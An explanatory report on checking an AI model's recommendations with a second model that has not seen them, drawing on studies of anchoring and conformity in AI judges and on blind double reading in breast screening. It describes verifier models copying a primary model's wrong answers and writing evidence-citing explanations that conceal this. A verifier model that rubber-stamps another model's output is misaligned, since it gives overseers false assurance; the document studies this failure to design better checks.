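# Checking an AI recommendation with a second model that has not seen it

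## What a blind second check is

A blind second check tests an AI model's recommendation by having a second model, or a person, work through the same case from the original records without knowing what the first model concluded. Someone compares the two answers only after the second is finished. The alternative is to show the second model the first answer and ask whether it is right. This choice predates AI. Hospitals face it when a second person checks a high-risk drug, and fingerprint laboratories face it when a second examiner checks a match.

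In an invented example, an insurer uses a language model to read household claim files. For each claim, the model recommends paying or refusing and writes a short memo with its reasons. This is the primary model, meaning the AI model that analyses a case first and makes the recommendation. A second model, the verifier, checks its work. A person who does the same job is also called a verifier. The raw data are the original records of the case, before the primary model has selected, summarised or labelled anything. Here they are the policy, the claim form, a letter from the policyholder, a plumber's report and some photographs.

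In one of these files, a pipe burst on 14 February while the family was away. The policy excludes water damage in a house that has stood empty for more than 30 days in a row. According to the letter, the family left on 2 January, came home on 9 January and left again on 20 January. The primary model overlooks the return, counts 43 days from 2 January and recommends refusing. The correct count is 25 days from 20 January, so the insurer owes the money.

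### Three ways to check the claim

| | Sighted check | Fresh-session review | Blind check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier receives | The claim file, together with the primary model's recommendation, its reasons and perhaps its confidence | The finished memo, without the conversation that produced it | The raw data and the question, with nothing from the primary model |
| What it returns | Agreement or an objection | A list of faults in the memo, which may be empty | Its own recommendation to pay or refuse, with reasons |
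| What its agreement can show | A reader who already knew the answer found no reason to reject it | The memo holds together on its own terms | Two separate readings of the file led to the same answer |

In a sighted check, the verifier sees the first answer before giving its own. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) gives a hospital example in *Independent Double Checks*: someone holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" ISMP considers this ineffective because the request influences the person checking. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* calls this a primed double check. In the burst pipe case, a sighted verifier would read in the memo that the house had been empty since 2 January, look for that date in the letter and find it. It could still notice the sentence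 about 9 January, but the memo gives it no reason to look for it.

Fresh-session review is review by a model that sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) models a reviewer inside the original conversation as producing findings according to P(findings | artifact, G), where the artifact is the finished work and G is the transcript of its making. For a reviewer in a fresh session, this becomes P(findings | artifact). Removing G is meant to stop a model from defending its own earlier reasoning. To measure what different reviewers catch, Song used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted on purpose for the test.

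A check in a fresh session is still not blind if the verifier reads the memo, because the memo contains the answer. The memo also limits what the verifier can discover. If it starts the count at 2 January and subtracts correctly, a verifier without the letter cannot tell whether that start date is wrong.

In a blind check, the verifier reaches its own answer without access to the primary model's answer, reasoning or confidence. Forensic science has a close counterpart in the checking of fingerprint comparisons. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), a draft from a US forensic standards organisation, distinguishes blind verification from "open" verification. An open verifier receives the first examiner's documentation and conclusion, while a blind verifier receives only unmarked, unenhanced images and must not know the conclusion or the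 "observed data used to support the conclusion". That last condition is easy to break. If the insurer deleted the word "refuse" from the memo but passed on its timeline, the verifier would still receive a count that begins on the wrong day.

A blind check is also informative when the second model disagrees with the first. If only two answers are possible and one of them is correct, one of the models must be wrong, so the insurer knows which file to review.

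### Anchoring

The first answer is hidden to avoid anchoring, the pull of a previously seen answer or number on a later judgement. In the standard demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% in the group that had seen 10 and 45% in the group that had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) takes this experiment as the starting point for its study of AI judges.

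The participants could see that the wheel's number carried no information. A competent model's recommendation does carry some, so a verifier has reason to lean towards it. But if the verifier agrees partly because of the primary model's recommendation, the insurer is counting one opinion as two.

Hiding the recommendation removes one anchor but may leave others. Tversky and Kahneman also gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students anchored on their own first few multiplications, without anyone suggesting a figure to them. A blind verifier could similarly anchor on 2 January, since it is the first date in the policyholder's letter.

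### Two meanings of independence

People who design checks usually call good ones "independent", a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean that the verifier has not seen the first answer, or that it does not share the first checker's errors. Blinding ensures only that the verifier has not seen the first answer.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for nuclear and other facilities, defines a check as independent if watching or taking part in the original work has not influenced the verifier. Someone who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label and turn the valve will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, so the guide recommends separating the two people by time and distance. It justifies independent verification with the further assumption that two operators are unlikely to make the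 same mistake independently, but distance alone does not make that true.

Other fields use "independent" even more loosely. OSAC's forensic glossary entry *verification (phase of examination method)* defines an "independent" examination as an autonomous one, but the examiner may know the earlier conclusion. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought a double check had to be independent, and three quarters preferred to do the check together.

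*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes two ways opinions can depend on each other. They are causally dependent when one affects another, and probabilistically dependent when they are correlated. Even people who have never met can hold correlated opinions if something else affects them all, as when jurors judge a defendant more kindly on sunny days. Two competent jurors also tend to agree because both respond to the truth, and this correlation is welcome. The harmful kind is the correlation that remains once the correct answer is held fixed. Blinding prevents the first answer from affecting the second, but it does not remove correlation caused by shared influences such as the weather.

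People who work separately can still make mistakes on the same cases. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The programs used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more. Individually, the programs were very reliable, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were unrelated.

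Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson tested a single small problem and warn that the result may not extend to other programs. It does show that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

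Error correlation is the degree to which two checkers are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. It is zero when Pr(verifier wrong | primary wrong) = Pr(verifier wrong), meaning that the verifier is as likely to err on cases the primary model got wrong as on cases overall. Suppose that each model gets 100 of 1,000 insurance claims wrong. Without error correlation, the verifier errs on about 10 of the 100 claims the primary model got wrong. The only answers are "pay" and "refuse", so on those 10 the models agree and the check misses the error. If the verifier errs on 50 of the 100 instead, the check misses 50 errors, but the models agree on 900 claims rather than 820, so an insurer that judged the check by its agreement rate would conclude that it had improved.

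Buying the verifier from another company does not guarantee that it is independent because, as Song notes, a different model may still have the same training data or correlated errors.

Two checkers can also both be wrong when neither has reasoned badly. Suppose the family had telephoned instead of writing, and the call handler had typed "2 January" instead of "20 January", with no mention of an earlier trip. Both models would correctly count 43 days from the wrong date. ISMP calls mistakes with outside causes, such as poor labels and unclearly presented information, exogenous errors. It contrasts them with endogenous errors, such as one person's slip in calculating a dose. An independent double check is likely to catch the slip, but less likely to catch an error caused by a bad label, because the second person reads the same label.

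More verifiers would not help. In the classical model of jury voting, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that when every juror relies on the same evidence, the probability of a correct verdict converges instead to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A tenth blind verifier would count 43 days like the other nine. The insurer would need a different record, such as a recording of the call.

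### One claim in five steps

With the letter in the file and the dates in it correct, the burst-pipe claim would go through a blind check as follows.

1. Prepare the file. The insurer's software copies the policy, claim form, letter, plumber's report and photographs into a new folder and leaves behind everything that the primary model wrote. Small leftovers matter. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe how an earlier score can remain in the text that a later model receives, for instance as a metadata tag on a revised document. A status field with the words "refusal pending" would give the answer away in the same manner.

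2. Run the verifier. It starts in a new session with the folder and the question that the primary model had: under this policy, should the insurer pay this claim or refuse it? The instructions must not hint at the answer either. If the insurer sent only refusals for checking and mentioned this in the prompt, the verifier would know the recommendation before it opened the file.

3. Record the answer. The verifier returns "pay", on the ground that the house stood empty from 20 January to 14 February, which is 25 days. The software stores this answer before it releases anything from the primary model. OSAC recommends the same order for fingerprints: the blind verifier completes and documents an examination first, and may see the original examiner's conclusion only after that.

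4. Compare. The software sets "refuse" beside "pay" and flags the claim. It also sets the reasons side by side, and 43 days against 25 points straight to the date of departure. Reasons deserve a look even when the recommendations match. Had one model refused because of the empty house and the other because of an unpaid premium, the shared word "refuse" would have concealed a disagreement about the facts.

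5. Settle. Arbitration is the step that decides a case when the first and second answers differ. OSAC requires the examiner and the verifier to enter a conflict-resolution procedure at this point. The insurer likewise treats neither answer as the winner by default. A claims handler opens the letter, finds the sentence about the return on 9 January, and approves the payment.

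## How a model that sees the first answer is drawn towards it

An experimenter can isolate the effect of seeing a first answer by giving a model the same case twice and changing only whether the prompt includes that answer. Several research groups ran experiments like this on language models in 2026.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested models that grade text. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of middling to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight other models then scored each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts stayed fixed while the prompt took one of three forms:

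- The baseline prompt contained the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt added a note that the answer was a revision.
- The anchored prompt added the same note, an attempt number and a "prior score".

The prior score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, unrelated to the quality of the text, but the prompt presented it as a real evaluation. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran every combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the anchored prompt with the baseline.

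| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, all but Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though Llama 3.3 70B's scores changed too little to matter in practice. The huge number of calls makes the estimates precise for these judges on these 20 texts, but less so for other texts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the interval runs from −1.14 to −0.25, so the size of its shift depends heavily on what it is grading. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 points on average, while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about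 0.3. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may respond differently.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the probability GPT-4.1 gave each digit when scoring one piece of creative writing. Without a prior score, the model gave 5 a probability of 93%. With one, it gave 4 a probability of nearly 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. With the wheel of fortune, a higher number led people to higher estimates. GPT-4.1 seems instead to have reacted to being told that an earlier version had failed.

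Since the prior scores were random, an independent judge would have given the same average score with and without them. The shift therefore shows that most of these judges were not independent. However, the anchored prompt also contained an attempt number, which could have caused the shift instead of the prior score. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the results do not show whether a generous earlier score would raise the marks. The judges also could not have known that the scores were random. An earlier score usually carries some information about a text, and a judge that takes it into account may do better.

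A misleading number in the prompt can raise or lower the number of errors a model reports. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o looked for errors in a short passage. With no number in the prompt, it reported one error, the word "theirselves". When the prompt gave a misleading count of six, it reported exactly six, reaching that total by objecting to spacing and to a correct use of "a". On another passage, a Claude model went from 11 reported errors to two when the misleading count was two. These are single passages chosen as illustrations, so they show that the count can move in either direction but not how often it does.

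### A wrong label on real cases

Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 samples from a compliance system for messaging campaigns. People had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had classified the same samples and got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 now acted as the verifier.

On the 222 samples that Llama had misclassified, GPT-4.1 found the correct label 48 times when it did not see Llama's label and 25 times when it did. The correction rate fell from 21.6% to 11.3%, which the paper describes as blocking 48% of corrections. When GPT-4.1 was told that the sample was a revision but did not see the label, the rate was 23.0%, almost unchanged from 21.6%.

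Hiding Llama's label from GPT-4.1 nearly doubled the number of corrections. GPT-4.1 still made the same mistake as Llama on 146 of the 222 samples, because the two models tended to misread the same messages.

Kapetanovic and colleagues attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 samples that Llama had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%). Its accuracy on the 219 samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The wrong labels on the first 222 samples are closer to what a verifier would see in practice, because a model produced them by misclassifying the messages.

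### A message with reasons

A primary model's recommendation usually comes with a memo arguing for it, unlike a score or label. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model (the primary model, in this report's terms) answer a question with its reasoning, then passed the result to a second model (the verifier). The verifier also had the evidence, such as the relevant passages or the structure of a database.

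The questions came from five public test sets, one on writing database queries and four on understanding text. GPT-4o-mini was the main primary model and got between 13% and 61% of the questions wrong, depending on the set. The verifiers were GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

Gong and colleagues ran each verifier three times without the message and counted a question as solvable for that verifier if at least two of the three answers were correct. Across the five verifiers, there were 2,667 solvable cases. With the message in the prompt, the verifiers got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong. The rate ranged from 1 in 67 for GPT-4o-mini on one set of text questions to 24 in 75 for Kimi K2.6 on the database queries.

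These figures cover both correct and wrong messages. A follow-up experiment used only questions that the verifier could solve and the primary model had got wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, GPT-4o-mini got 17 of 64 such questions wrong when it saw the message and one wrong when the same prompt contained no message. DeepSeek V3.2 got ten of 64 wrong with the message and one without it, and Kimi K2.6 got three of 70 wrong with it and none without it.

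When the verifiers went wrong, they nearly always copied the primary model's wrong answer. In an audit of 82 lost answers, 77 matched it, as did 49 of 51 in the follow-up experiment, which also covered a second question set. Copying is worse than giving a different wrong answer, because a different answer would still disagree with the primary model and prompt a review, while a copied one appears to confirm the mistake.

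The conclusion can have this effect even when the argument stays the same. Gong and colleagues took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. GPT-4o-mini had answered 48 questions correctly with the original messages on LBMusique, another set of text questions, and it got 12 of them wrong with the changed ones. It got 9 of 81 wrong on HotpotQA but only 1 of 33 on the database queries. DeepSeek V3.2 followed a similar pattern, and Kimi K2.6 was barely affected.

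A verifier can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong answer. One question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the passages mentioned a league win on 20 March 2005 and a cup win on 1 December 2010. Working alone, DeepSeek V3.2 correctly chose 2010. After a message that gave the 2005 date, its written reasoning quoted the passage about the league win and left out the cup win. A sighted verifier could make the same mistake with the dates in the burst-pipe claim.

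Two annotators read 60 such explanations from DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 and found that nearly all cited relevant evidence before following the wrong answer. In one, DeepSeek wrote that the other model "oddly picks" its answer, then gave the same answer "for consistency". An explanation that quotes the file is therefore not enough to show an insurer that the verifier worked independently.

### Several peers who agree

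A verifier at the end of a long workflow may see several earlier answers that all agree. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then answered again after seeing short statements, without reasons, from six simulated peers. In the baseline version, three peers chose the correct option and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

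With these mixed peers, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. That rose to 62.9% when all six peers chose the same wrong option. When all six chose the correct option, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7% with mixed peers.

Qu and colleagues conclude from the two increases, 47 points against 19, that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. The baseline probably exaggerates the difference, because the mixed peers already favoured the correct option by three votes to one, which helped models keep right answers and correct wrong ones. Without subtracting the baseline, the figures are 63% and 51%. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder.

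The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5 7B almost always followed its peers, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers when they were all wrong and correcting 98.2% of its mistakes when they were all right. Gemma 2 9B mostly ignored them, with figures of 18.4% and 5.0%.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 larger open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). The table gives the share of correct answers that models replaced with the peers' wrong answer.

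| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who sounded certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who gave a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The row with one wrong peer is the closest to an ordinary check in which the second model sees the first answer. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at correct answers that a model had kept after seeing one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

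More accurate models gave way less often, but size made no difference among these 23. Size does seem to matter for the smallest models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which used groups of seven peers, models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed to a unanimous wrong group about 28% of the time, compared with 7% for models of 27 billion or more. One correct peer among the seven did not help the small models, which stopped following the wrong answer only when the correct peers approached a majority.

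Subject matter had an even stronger effect. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, conformity was highest where the models were least accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between conformity and accuracy. This is a problem for sighted checks, because the verifier is most influenced by the first answer in the cases that are hardest for it.

### Warnings, longer reasoning and new labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the verifier to ignore the earlier answer, but the results vary with the task. Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores when grading one summary, and the average score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. The warning worked much better on the compliance messages that Llama had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label, and it switched to that label on seven of 163 samples. On the messages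 that Llama had misclassified, the label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning. Gong and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the evidence took precedence over the other model's draft, and it lost 16 of 64 HotpotQA questions, one fewer than without the instruction.

Asking the verifier to reason step by step is no more dependable. For GPT-4.1 and the summary, it made the score fall further, by 0.63 points in total. In Gong and colleagues' experiment on HotpotQA, GPT-5.4 abandoned 32% of its correct answers with step-by-step reasoning and 15% without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Kimi K2.6 improved on LBMusique, but still followed the wrong message in 10 of 18 cases. Qu and colleagues found that when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%,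 but it also made models less likely to accept a correction. If the first answer is in the prompt, the verifier can reason its way towards it, as DeepSeek did with the football dates.

Perhaps the models just need to think for longer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 managerial decisions, five of which contained an irrelevant number as an anchor. Seven models chose from a scale of options with and without the manipulation. The bias score was

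s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average positions chosen with and without the manipulation, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means movement in the direction expected of people. Anchoring averaged 0.163, or about a sixth of the length of the scale.

Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the models' reasoning, and found no reliable decline in anchoring as they used more. But the number of tokens they used varied less than the limits did. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest one. The anchors were also numbers in a business scenario, not another model's answers. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average (p = 0.057), which is too little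 evidence to rely on.

Another option is to make the source sound less trustworthy. Gong and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini the same wrong messages labelled as a teammate's work, labelled as an unverified tool's output, and with no source. It lost 17, 16 and 18 of the 64 questions respectively. Labels have had more effect in medicine. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the same wrong diagnosis in the same words and changed only who was said to have suggested it. The model's final accuracy was 64.9% when the source was described as experienced clinicians and 71.8% when it was described as neighbours without medical training.

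A label can change how much weight a model gives to an answer, but it does not help the model tell whether the answer is right. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of peers with titles such as "team leader" from one to five, models moved towards those peers' answer by about 30 percentage points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong.

Gong and colleagues also had the verifier answer before it saw the message and then let it revise. On all four sets of text questions, this failed to protect the verifier's correct answers from wrong messages. The check therefore has to use the answer that the verifier gave before it read the message. A debate between models after both have answered similarly risks turning correct answers into wrong ones.

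### The trade-off between resisting and accepting

A verifier that never changed its answer would resist every wrong answer from its peers but also reject every useful correction. Hussain and Nielbo measure resistance and receptivity separately. Resistance is the share of its correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong, and receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are unanimously right.

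Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions that asked for an immediate answer. Every instruction that reliably increased Resistance also reduced Receptivity. Reflection, the most effective instruction from earlier research, raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered Receptivity by 15.3. They wrote another instruction to avoid this problem, telling the model to abandon its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised Resistance by 4.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 10.7. When they plotted the two measures against each other, the results for all five instructions and for no instruction lay close to a single downward-sloping line.

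One explanation is that the model can't tell a peer that is confident and wrong from one that is confident and right. An instruction can make it trust its peers more or less, but it needs some evidence of its own to judge which of them are right.

A model can get this evidence by working out the answer. Hussain and Nielbo also asked models to reason through each question before giving a final answer. In 20 MMLU subjects where answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, Resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. No other method improved both. In the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall, reasoning made little difference to either. On GPQA, where the models averaged only 36.9% accuracy, reasoning raised Resistance and lowered Receptivity, as the other methods did, presumably because many of the derivations were wrong.

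Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which usually calls for caution. However, a rater who knew only the written rule put 56 of the 57 subjects in the same groups as they did, so the division is not arbitrary. The gain in Receptivity is less certain, with an interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

The models in this experiment reasoned with their peers' answer already in the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that a model should complete its own derivation, where it can, before it sees what others have said. They did not test this, but it makes sense, because an answer the verifier has not seen cannot influence its derivation. Hiding the answer helps only with questions the verifier can work out from the file. If an insurance claim depended on an obscure fact missing from the file, a verifier that had not seen the memo would have to guess.

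### When the first answer is right

A primary model worth using will usually be right, so hiding its answer also withholds useful information. On one set of 120 text questions in Gong and colleagues' study, the primary model was right 87% of the time. Seeing its message helped the weaker verifier but hurt the stronger one. GPT-4o-mini could solve 67 of the questions alone. With the message, it got one of those wrong but solved 29 others. GLM-5 could solve 100 alone, but with the message it got nine of those wrong and solved only two others.

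The set-up may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's gain. It was both the primary model and the verifier, and it did far better as the primary model, where it wrote out its reasoning, than as the verifier, where it was prompted to extract an answer. A blind verifier that could write out its reasoning might have found some of those 29 answers itself. When the verifier had the evidence, the message made almost no difference to average accuracy across all the verifiers and question sets (−0.6 percentage points, interval −4.1 to +3.3), because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

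Models can also reject a wrong answer that they have seen. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model had to check wrong answers from an unnamed "candidate". It changed 99% of the answers that were unrelated to the question, 93% of those that were easy to tell from the truth and 75% of those that were hard to tell from it. A competent primary model's mistakes are likely to be hard to tell from the truth, so a verifier that sees them might catch most of them but still miss a substantial share.

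Fang and colleagues' study of medical diagnosis shows both the benefit and the harm. They gave seven models the clinical findings from 1,035 cases over several turns and asked for a diagnosis without offering any options. The models then received other people's opinions, but no new clinical findings, and could revise their diagnosis or abstain. Abstentions counted as wrong.

GPT-5-mini diagnosed 72.9% of cases correctly without advice. Its accuracy fell to 58.7% when clinicians suggested a wrong diagnosis, and rose to 90.1% when the prompt described a panel of five clinicians, four of whom supported the correct diagnosis. The accuracy of Med42-8B, a medical model, changed much more, from 46.2% without advice to 7.7% with the wrong suggestion and 84.7% with the mostly correct panel.

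Some of the improvement came just from seeing the correct diagnosis. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% after advice that named only the wrong diagnosis, and 82.9% after advice that named both the wrong and the correct one without saying how many clinicians supported each. Fang and colleagues suggest that a correct answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In the main results, GPT-5-mini gained 17.2 points from the mostly correct panel and lost 14.2 from the wrong suggestion. If those were the only two kinds of advice, it would benefit on average if more than about 45% of the advice was good, a standard most primary models would meet.

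This is a strong case for showing a model the first answer if the aim is to get the best possible answer from it. But the aim of a check is to find the primary model's mistakes. Suppose there are *a* cases that the primary model gets wrong and the verifier would get right alone, and *b* cases where the reverse is true. If the verifier sees the first answer, it adopts it in a share *h* of the first group and a share *r* of the second. The number of correct answers it gives changes by *br* − *ah*, which may well be positive, but it catches *ah* fewer mistakes, however large *r* is.

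Suppose again that an insurer has 1,000 claims, each model gets 100 of them wrong, and their errors are uncorrelated. Then *a* and *b* are both 90. The table uses *h* = 22.8% and *r* = 59.6% from Hussain and Nielbo's results for unanimous peers on MMLU.

| | Blind check | Sighted check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the verifier | 900 | 933 |
| Claims on which the models disagree | 180 | 105 |
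| Primary model's errors among those claims | 90 | 69 |
| Primary model's errors that the check misses | 10 | 31 |

The sighted verifier is more accurate than the blind one and sends fewer claims for review, but it misses three times as many of the primary model's errors. A single primary model would probably influence the verifier less than a group of four. At the 11.2% that Hussain and Nielbo found for one wrong peer, the sighted check would catch about 80 errors and miss 20, which is still twice as many as the blind check misses. The blind check catches more errors but leaves more disagreements for someone to settle, and half of those disagreements turn out to be the verifier's own mistakes.

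## What blinding has changed when people check people

Radiologists, forensic examiners and nurses also check each other's work, and some of them do it blind. Unlike tests on language models, their experience can provide results from real cases, including what happened after two people disagreed. The best evidence comes from breast screening, because hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer.

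### Breast screening in England

In the English breast screening programme, two trained readers look at each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. The screening software's blind mode shows the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

Some centres blind the second reader and others do not. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to compare blind and sighted second readers across 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The second reader worked blind for 34.2% of the women.

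Second readers agreed with the first reader's recalls more often when sighted. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if sighted and 69.8% if blind. These percentages are adjusted for the woman's age and for differences between readers and between centres. In the raw figures for all screens, second readers disagreed with 33.0% of the first reader's recalls when sighted and 38.6% when blind. The readers were experienced, since the programme requires them to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

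Seeing the first reader's opinion made no difference when that opinion was "no recall". In those cases, second readers recalled 2.33% of women at a first screen if blind and 2.32% if sighted. A likely reason is that about 95% of women get this result from the first reader, so the second reader learns very little from seeing it. A recall, by contrast, suggests there is something to find. Because recalls are rare, disagreement across all women rose only slightly, from 3.37% to 3.57%.

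The table gives the outcomes after arbitration, converted to rates per 100,000 women.

| | Blind second reader | Sighted second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3,961 | 4,156 |
| Recalled women with cancer | 877 | 855 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 3,083 | 3,301 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

More disagreement went with fewer recalls. When a sighted reader goes along with a mistaken recall, the woman usually goes for tests without anyone looking at her mammograms again. If a blind reader disagrees with the recall, the mammograms go to arbitration, where someone can dismiss the false alarm. The model's percentages imply that blinding sends about 49 more women to arbitration for every 1,000 the first reader recalls at a first screen. Most recalls are false alarms, so an arbitrator will often be right to dismiss them.

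Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. The odds of finding one were 1.029 times as high with a blind second reader (95% interval 0.970 to 1.089). Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, to estimate how many the readers had missed. Screening detected 82.4% of cancers with a blind second reader and 82.6% with a sighted one, so the apparent benefit of blinding in England was fewer false alarms.

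Even that benefit may not be due to blinding. Nobody assigned the centres to blind or sighted reading at random, and the first readers' recall rates also differed, although no first reader could have been influenced by a second opinion. First readers recalled 5.09% of women in the blind group and 5.35% in the sighted group. That gap of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the 0.45-point gap between the two groups of second readers.

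Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or served a different population. Alternatively, blinding may have caused the gap, either because first readers behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their opinion or because regular blind reading improved everyone's judgement. The data cannot separate these effects from differences between centres.

Six centres used both methods, and among their 179,573 women, blinding was again associated with fewer recalls (odds ratio 0.883, interval 0.834 to 0.933). This makes it less likely that differences between centres fully explain the association. However, readers chose whether to use the blind mode, so those who used it may have differed from those who did not.

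The evidence that sighted second readers follow the first reader's recalls is harder to explain in other ways. If readers at the blind centres were stricter about whom to recall, the second readers there should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had cleared, but they did not. Stricter first readers would also tend to recall more obvious cases, so second readers should agree with them more often.

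### The Dutch programme, where one recall was enough

Klompenhouwer and colleagues made a similar comparison in the south of the Netherlands, where the programme had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. The results, reported by Cooper and colleagues, differ from the English ones in almost every respect.

| | England, blind | England, sighted | Netherlands, blind | Netherlands, sighted |
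|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the readers disagree | Arbitration | Arbitration | Recall | Recall |
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| False alarms among all women | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers that screening caught | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 75.5% |

In the Netherlands, blinding was associated with a higher share of cancers caught, but also with more false alarms and more biopsies of harmless tissue. These biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens when guided by ultrasound, and from 4.7 to 5.9 when guided by X-ray.

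Much of the contrast comes from the different rules. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader could add a recall but never cancel one, so extra disagreement could only produce more recalls, some of which found cancer. In England, an arbitrator could cancel a recall that only one reader supported.

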